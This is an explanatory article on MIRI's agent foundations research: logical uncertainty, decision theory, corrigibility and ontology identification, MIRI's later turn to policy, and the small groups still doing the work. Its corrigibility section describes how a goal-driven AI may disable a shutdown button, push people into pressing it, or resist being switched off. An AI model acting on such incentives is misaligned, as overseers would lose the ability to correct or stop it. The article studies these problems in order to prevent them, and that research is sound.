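# Alignment theory after MIRI: the researchers who still think agent foundations can be solved

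## What is agent foundations, and which problems did MIRI set out to solve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation founded in 2000, was one of the first groups to work on it full time. Its agent foundations programme was mathematical research on what it means for a system to have beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions, aimed at making powerful AI safe. MIRI pursued this research for about a decade, then turned to policy and closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

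The programme's founding document is Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each major problem area. MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" in July 2016, to distinguish this agenda from a second one it was starting, on machine learning.

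Soares and Fallenstein's case for theory starts from the limits of testing. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A system more intelligent than its designers could surprise them in far stranger ways, with far higher stakes, so besides good test results they would need to know why the system should behave well outside the test.

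Their example of that kind of knowledge was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because a position doesn't determine the next move the way each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but understanding it makes clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable account of general intelligence. They granted that engineers might build a superintelligence without one, using heuristics they only partly understood, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it.

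### The standard theory, and what it leaves out

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. In Bayesian updating, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the new observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to two thirds, and if any toss lands tails, it drops to zero.

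Marcus Hutter combined these ideas in AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. AIXI is uncomputable, and it sits outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the field, uses two characters to illustrate the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the real world she reasons about, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff. She can alter her own mind, and the world may contain copies of her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but MIRI wanted a theory of agents like Emmy.

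### 1. Learning without realizability

Bayesian learning works by ruling out hypotheses, so its strongest guarantees assume that the true environment is among the initial hypotheses. This assumption is called realizability. Emmy generally cannot satisfy it, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy and would not fit in her head.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 75% of the time or that it lands heads 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 75% hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so if the odds start even, they are always 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, that difference wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner swings forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

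Without realizability, one guarantee still holds, but only for prediction. If a hypothesis has prior probability *p*, the learner's total prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that hypothesis's error by at most −log *p*. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

A solution would be a theory of rational belief for agents inside their world that is as well founded as Bayesian theory is for agents outside it. Soares and Fallenstein broke this into three parts: which environments contain a given agent, how to weight the simpler ones, and how to score the agent's performance. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a later attempt to solve the same problem.

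### 2. Logical uncertainty

A reasoner can know exactly how a machine works and still not know what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box in which an elaborate chain of levers and ramps drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone with the full blueprint may be unable to work out which chute the ball will fall into. Almost all practical reasoning involves this kind of uncertainty, including any reasoning about what a piece of software will do.

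Probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about what follows logically from what one already knows. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Starting with rough probabilities and updating on each theorem as it is proved doesn't help either. No computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis and the beliefs oscillate, as they did for the coin.

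MIRI needed a method that a computer could carry out, at least in principle, and that gives sensible probabilities to claims before a proof is found. For example, it should give a probability of about 10% that some remote digit of π is a 7, and the probabilities it gives to two claims that cannot both be true should add up to no more than 100%. Soares and Fallenstein expected problems 1 and 3 to depend on such a method.

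### 3. Decisions in a world that contains predictors

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in print in 1969. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the player's choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

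| | Predictor expected the closed box only | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action physically causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already settled and taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the contents, recommends taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000.

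This situation is ordinary for software, since another program can read its code or run a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If the program reasons causally, it treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the two moves cannot differ, so both copies defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. To do better, the program has to work out what its copy would do if the program made a move it will not actually make. Nobody had a satisfactory account of such "logical counterfactuals", or of what should happen when the other program is written in a different language or its moves match only 98% of the time.

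Reasoning about one's own choice can go wrong even without a second player. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, and takes the $10 by default. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and never takes the $10, and in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true. By studying its own code, the agent can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that a formal system that can prove this can also prove P itself. So a proof of P exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

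A solution would be a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and identifies the agent's best available action. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory came closest. Under this theory, the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to, so it leaves the $1,000 behind. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which leads back to problem 1.

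### 4. Trust in a successor agent

Humans may create superintelligence indirectly, by building a less capable system that improves itself or designs a successor. The outcome then depends on how well the original system judges the new version. The original cannot work out each of the successor's actions in advance, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be smarter than it, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor.

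Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on formal proof from trusting a successor on the natural ground that it reasons the same way and that this reasoning is sound. To vouch for its own reasoning in general, the agent would have to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. By the theorem, it could then prove every statement, including false ones. MIRI's researchers named this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its future self without good reason has the opposite problem, since it may put off a task forever, confident each day that it will do it later.

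A solution would state conditions under which an agent's properties, especially those that make it safe, survive every change the agent chooses to make to itself. Researchers say that such properties "tile". When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, the known results covered only limited kinds of agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

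### 5. Corrigibility

A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown by its human overseers. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist both, because it can do more to achieve its goal if it keeps running and the goal stays the same. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the problem in a small model, an agent with a shutdown button, and sets five conditions for the agent's utility function. The function must make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no incentive to prevent the press, and give it no incentive to cause the press. It must also make the agent build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise let the agent pursue its normal task.

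The obvious design rewards the agent for the normal task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10, the chance of a press is one half, and the agent loses 1 if it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone yields 6 on average and disabling it yields 9, so the agent disables it. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. The agent is indifferent only if shutting down is worth exactly 10. Armstrong's technique of utility indifference generalises this balance. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, and Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five conditions.

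Soares and colleagues also rejected two simpler fixes. The first was to penalise deception, but the agent will then search for forms of manipulation that the penalty's definition misses. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal and have it learn the goal from people, but it will still resist any change to the way it learns. If told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, for example, it may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist attempts to switch it off. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist.

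Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by the five conditions. Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, condenses them to three and considers the problem more one of engineering than of philosophy.

### 6. Ontology identification

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model of the world. People state their goals in terms of their own ontology, and a machine may learn a different one.

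MIRI's example is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. In the version on the forum LessWrong, the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects, and the agent later discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing labeled "carbon atom". A chemist would count any atom with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The agent's utility function still refers to the carbon atoms of the old model and has no rule for finding what replaces them in the new one.

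Diamond is an easy case. According to Demski and Garrabrant, everything people value seems to exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, well above the level of atoms. A solution would find what a goal stated in one ontology refers to in a world-model that uses another, including models nobody foresaw when they wrote the goal. Any scheme for teaching an AI human values by example needs something like this, because the examples have to be about things in the AI's model. John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents approaches the problem by studying the concepts themselves.

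### Logical induction

MIRI's largest success came on problem 2. In July 2016, *New paper* (2016) promised news of "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", and in September Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on the subject.

The idea is to treat beliefs as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for 75% confidence that it is true. Each day a slow, reliable theorem-prover adds to its list of proved sentences, and traders buy and sell at the day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the sentences proved so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over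 all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence is proved, the trader risks a limited sum. After that, every purchase earns a certain 50 cents, so the profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10.

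The logical induction criterion is that no trader can exploit the market with a strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently). It weakens the standard used in an old argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person's beliefs should never permit a series of bets that is certain to lose. Avoiding all such bets requires knowing every logical truth, but a limited reasoner can hope to avoid the ones an efficient opponent could find.

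Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. On day *n*, it takes the first *n* traders from a list of all efficient traders, caps their losses, gives less weight to those further down the list, and combines them into one trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. These prices prevent any single trader from exploiting the market, because if one could, the combined trader could too. The proof requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices because some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader bought that sentence at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, the market would have no stable price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price, so the market can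 settle there.

This criterion implies that prices converge, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1, every disprovable sentence has probability 0, and the rest obey the laws of probability. The more striking results concern what happens before the limit. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For all large enough *n*, the algorithm gives high probability by day *n* to "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2", however long the program would take to run. It also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, if the digits are in fact hard to predict, and to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

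Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has 12 of them, and one of the others is provably incompatible with properties it does have. The algorithm also lacks efficiency, one of the 17, and they describe its runtime as "abysmal". It finds patterns by going through all possible trading strategies. If the list runs in order of length, a trader whose program is 100 bits long may not enter until around day 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, and then with very little weight. There is also no general way to compute how long a theorem's price will take to come close to $1, because a formula for the waiting time would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no algorithm can do. Garrabrant and colleagues called the result a partial solution, of theoretical interest but no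 practical use as it stood, and hoped it would lead to usable methods.

The algorithm also cannot choose which questions to work on, and it makes no decisions. An agent facing problem 3 needs to know what would follow if its program produced an output that it does not produce. In the limit, a logical inductor assigns probability zero to the program producing that output, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that its answers to such questions would be reasonable.

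## What did MIRI conclude about its own research?

MIRI published its paper on logical induction in September 2016, and the following year it shifted its main focus to a different kind of research. It had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation took up alignment instead. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. It made agent foundations its main focus only in 2013.

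In December 2020 MIRI's leaders wrote that a research project MIRI started in 2017 had "largely failed". People often quote the phrase as if it were MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and the main reason it gave was that the research was unlikely to produce useful results in the time available.

### The project that "largely failed"

MIRI kept the 2017 research secret by default, so outsiders know only its outline. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the part he found most exciting as an attempt to lay new foundations for AI that people could both build and align. He wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. A network trained this way may work well without anyone understanding how.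 MIRI also looked for parts of cognition that a system could carry out transparently, and experimented with some specific alignment problems. It later described the whole programme as "engineering-heavy", a description that doesn't really fit theoretical work such as logical induction.

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He also thought the field was working to a deadline, so it was better to drop a project that moved too slowly for one that might still shape the first advanced systems. Many at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory.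 Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI published so little of this work that outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right.

MIRI reported in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made less progress than expected on the new research it had described in 2018. On LessWrong, it said the research directions it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". In the December 2020 update, MIRI also named two lines of work on its older problems, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public research of the year. A standard model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with fixed inputs and outputs. In Cartesian frames, that boundary is derived, and it depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation. How to draw it is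 a question about embedded agents, and so belongs to agent foundations.

The confusion probably comes from the word "foundations". The 2017 project also sought foundations, and some writers use "agent foundations" loosely for any basic research on how agents work.

Still, Soares and Yudkowsky were not putting their own time into the older programme either. In 2022 a colleague at MIRI explained that, as far as the colleague understood them, they thought MIRI's research had produced results, but too slowly to affect humanity's survival.

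### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, while supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2023 its leaders changed their minds about where to put their effort. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than they had expected. That March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

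In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would keep funding some alignment research, but had become more doubtful that such work "will have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. Harlan (2024) gave the same reason for the shift in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, writing that humanity looked less and less likely to solve alignment in time.

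In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52.

A staff member added a dissent to Bourgon's announcement. They argued that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

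The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had founded the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. They also called the team's work "stellar".

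Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and the process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. People inside and outside MIRI told him he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he planned to.

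On LessWrong, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop the kind of research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Another member of MIRI's staff replied that the leaders lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although this person thought the field did more good than harm. MIRI was still sponsoring other alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The reply suggests that even with a pause, MIRI's leaders might have preferred to back something else.

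Demski also criticized MIRI's secrecy. He said people at MIRI always had an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He believed secret research goes significantly slower because it gets less feedback, though he noted that some at MIRI disagreed. This criticism applies more to the 2017 project than to agent foundations, much of which MIRI published.

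In a discussion of MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. By contrast, the employee said, an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had involved many people and produced essentially nothing, although it too had been the right bet. In the fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that it had focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and had worked on raising the alarm since then. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

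### How hard do MIRI's leaders think alignment is?

In 2022 Soares complained that many people attributed his pessimism to a belief that alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, which he called "flatly false". He considered it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", as humanity had done before. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but people can observe a working mind from the inside, which they cannot do with particles. The one unusual obstacle he saw was that researchers would probably have to master general intelligence before they had spent much time working with it, because once they had AGI they were likely to kill everyone by accident within a few years.

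He had less hope because almost nobody was working on what he saw as the central difficulty, that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and a taste for food and sex helped them do so. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand what selection had favoured, they did not adopt it as their goal, but kept the same tastes and invented contraception.

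Soares expects a similar break when an AI becomes capable far outside the situations in which its developers trained it. An AI can learn the same reasoning skills from many different tasks, so its abilities should carry over to new areas. Nothing comparable steers its goals towards those its developers intended. Good behaviour in training would therefore be weak evidence of how the system will behave afterwards.

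In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) counted a few researchers supported by MIRI, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, among those tackling the hard problems. He guessed that, at the previous decade's pace, research like theirs would need a century to reach an understanding of minds good enough to align them.

He immediately qualified the guess, saying that early breakthroughs might lead to others and shorten the wait. Only three to six people were trying this sort of thing, he said, and if fifty were, one of them might find the idea that unlocks the rest. He foresaw "death by problem not assailed", but if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent research programmes that addressed the central difficulty, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even though he doubted each programme on its own.

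Soares's estimate of a century was for a group of three to six people, a detail left out by those who quote it as a measure of the problem itself. Taken literally, the estimate amounts to 300 to 600 years of full-time work for one person, which fifty people could finish in 6 to 12 years if the work divided perfectly among them. Research seldom divides that well, and Soares did not make this calculation. He was hoping that a larger group would include someone with the right idea.

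Yudkowsky was gloomier, but in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he denied that any of the difficulties he listed made alignment impossible in principle. He thought that people who had a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky's example was the activation function, the rule by which each unit in a neural network turns its input into an output. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that transmits the training signal badly through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is far simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt it. He thinks alignment may have solutions just as simple, but that nobody will know them in time.

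Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Scientists normally make progress by trial and error, and he wrote that people could work out how to align AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He set a low standard for success and would accept an AI that performed some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares adopted the same standard and thought it "silly" to seek provable guarantees of safety.

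Yudkowsky used stronger words in a later exchange with Kosoy. In a review of an article by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, Kosoy had divided the field into "Prosers", who trust experiments on existing systems more, and "Poets", who trust theory more and want to solve problems on paper before they appear. Yudkowsky rejected Kosoy's description of him as a typical Poet. He agreed that experiments on systems weak enough to be safe would not settle how dangerous ones behave, but he did not think solutions worked out on paper would succeed either. Even with such experiments to help, he wrote, guessing a solution was "impossibly hard". He advised humanity to "back off and augment", meaning to stop and make people more intelligent before going further.

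Kosoy asked how these more intelligent people would solve the problem, if not through experiments on weak systems or a clever theory. Yudkowsky replied that they could use any method they liked, once they had stopped expecting success from things that sometimes fail. He had guesses about the method but declined to share them, because he thought any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment its intelligence further.

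Soares had come to recommend the same thing. According to Bourgon's announcement in January 2024, both men believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, but should first enhance that ability, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Yudkowsky's list of the most important projects puts averting superintelligence first and augmenting adults second.

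In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. This could be true even if a solution exists and people could find it given enough time.

### What "intractable" can mean

Someone who calls the problem intractable may mean that MIRI's team could not solve it, that nobody ever could, that nobody will in time, or that humans cannot solve it without augmentation. Evidence for one of these claims may be weak evidence for another.

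MIRI's team did not solve most of the problems it set itself. It is harder to establish whether the team was incapable of solving them, and MIRI's leaders have not said that it was. Soares did not know why the 2017 project failed, Demski suspected that secrecy had slowed the organisation down, and agent foundations never had more than a few people working on it. The researchers who carried on can accept all of this, because it doesn't show what they might achieve with more people or a different approach.

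Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares believes that alignment is impossible in principle. MIRI now calls for AI development to stop until somebody has solved the problem, which suggests that it thinks a solution is possible. Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from the future illustrates his belief, but gives no independent reason to think that such a book could exist.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control AGI. *The Control Problem* makes a similar complaint. It argues that a founder's assurance doesn't prove that alignment is possible. Even after Kurt Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem, David Hilbert was still declaring that mathematicians would know the answers to their questions. The essay also accepts that the problem could be solvable but very hard, as flight was. These are good reasons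 to want a proof that alignment is possible, but they do not show that it is impossible.

MIRI changed its strategy because it concluded that nobody would solve the problem in time. This conclusion depends on two uncertain estimates. Soares guessed that the research would take a century, and MIRI's researchers expected AGI in 9 years. Modest errors in either estimate would not close the gap, but a much larger research effort or a long pause might, which is why MIRI turned to policy.

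Kosoy disputes both numbers. In a review of Christiano's article, Kosoy expected AI to take longer than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did, citing several algorithmic abilities that humans seem to have and the AI systems of the time lacked. Kosoy was also more confident in the research, especially the agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism.

Yudkowsky holds that humans cannot solve alignment without augmentation, at least if they get only one attempt with a dangerous system. His remark about a hundred years and unlimited retries is consistent with this, because nobody expects to get unlimited retries. Soares's position is less clear. In 2022 he said he believed in humanity's capacity to solve technical problems of this difficulty. By 2024 he thought people should not try at their present level of ability, which might mean he had lost that belief, or only that he thought the attempt too dangerous.

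Yudkowsky gave little argument for the claim in his replies to Kosoy. He named only one failing of present humans, their habit of expecting things to work that sometimes don't, and he did not explain why better methods could not correct for it. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is badly overconfident on questions of this kind, and Kosoy has some sympathy with that criticism.

Kosoy and Yudkowsky largely agree on the pause. Both want people to stop advancing AI's capabilities and think first, but they disagree about how to use the time. Kosoy believes researchers still have a great deal to learn from theory and from experiments on existing algorithms, and wants them to do that work now.

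## Who carried on, and why do they expect progress?

Kosoy and Alex Appel run CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and are its only researchers. Most groups still working on agent foundations in late 2026 are nearly as small. CORAL, the partnership of John Wentworth and David Lorell, Alex Altair's group Dovetail, and three prominent members of MIRI's former team total 13 to 15 people, several of them trainees on ten-week contracts. In 2022 Soares counted three to six people, but he included only those he thought were tackling the central difficulty.

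By comparison, Arb Research estimates in its third annual review of technical AI safety that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means improving the behaviour of existing language models by further training. Most of them work for AI companies.

### Groups, hosts and funders

Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher on the crowdfunding site Manifund, in a proposal titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The application raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. Part of this came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of speculative research. The rest came from MIRI, two grant-makers (the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund), and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one winner decides where it goes.

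Kosoy also directs AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa. On LessWrong, Kosoy describes the doctorate and the work for CORAL and ALTER as the same research. That research now appears in ordinary academic venues. The *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory* (2025) include a paper by Appel and Kosoy, and the next year's *Conference Program* lists a talk by Kosoy. Newcomers have also taken up the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) has fifteen authors, and neither Kosoy nor Appel is among them.

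Wentworth publishes an updated research plan around the end of each year. He applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue his research and perhaps release products that test his hypotheses, according to *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue with one of the fund's evaluators. *The Plan* (2024) made a product the next goal, so that its users would show how well the theory worked in practice. A year later he and Lorell had moved on to an open-ended search for the next piece of theory.

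Altair and Alfred Harwood lead Dovetail, which has no office and pays its fellows from an ARIA grant. Dovetail (2025) offered ten-week fellowships, with a possible extension to a full year, to people who could work at the level of graduate mathematics. The pay was £36,000 a year, pro rata. The leaders planned for four to six other members. One project on offer was an open problem that Wentworth and Lorell had posed. In April 2026 a bulletin from the University of Oxford (2026) advertised another round of fellowships.

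MIRI's former team did not regroup at a new organization. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied for funding on behalf of several members, but it received only small grants and the researchers kept applying separately. Demski is still active and spends part of his time mentoring newcomers. It is less clear what Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, also from the team, are doing in 2026.

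AFFINE has since turned to training, and held its first seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague. Thirty people took part, and the mentors included Demski and Kosoy. In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, the three organisers ask for two months' pay at the minimum wage while they prepare a second seminar for January 2027. Asked whether they would recommend the first seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10. The organisers had told them not to aim for results within the month, so the score doesn't measure research progress.

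In *Announcing*, Iliad invited about 35 people to a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. Iliad also runs a broader conference on mathematical alignment research, ILIAD, which brings together more than 100 people. Dellago has announced a new group, AIXI Labs, which plans to use the theory behind Hutter's AIXI to strengthen the case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop safeguards.

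Related work in universities usually goes by other names. Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon studies decision theory and game theory for AI systems that have to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation granted the lab $500,000 for 2021 to 2025. Conitzer now also has a group for conceptual research on safe AI.

The largest sums come from governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects, which works out at about £450,000 each. None of the three projects it describes in detail is agent foundations in MIRI's sense. They concern an AI that checks its own hypotheses,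 the economics of rules and incentives, and more predictable training methods.

Even so, the programme takes Kosoy's questions seriously. AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that proofs about uncomputable idealised learners don't apply to real systems. It asks for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and still lets an agent plan and learn in a reasonable time, and cites several of Kosoy's proposals. AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. Other academic grants should follow.

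ARIA matters more to the small groups, since it funds both CORAL and Dovetail. It also runs a much larger £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares these figures with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, put into technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

| Group | People | Host | Known funding | Latest sign of activity |
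|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Kosoy and Appel | Independent; Kosoy is also at ALTER and the Technion | ARIA, MIRI, two grant-makers, a donor lottery | Conference talk, 2026 |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 2 | Independent | Wentworth applied to the Long-Term Future Fund | Research plan for 2025 |
| Dovetail | Altair, Harwood and about 4 to 6 others | Independent | ARIA | Recruiting in spring 2026 |
| MIRI's former team | Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat | No shared host | Individual applications | Demski mentoring in 2026 |
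| AFFINE | 3 organisers | Independent | Small grants | Second seminar planned for January 2027 |
| Conitzer's groups | Conitzer and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon | Cooperative AI Foundation, to 2025 | Publications in 2026 |
| Alignment Project | 60 funded projects | AISI | £27 million from governments, companies and donors | Closed to applications |

### Kosoy: learning in place of proof

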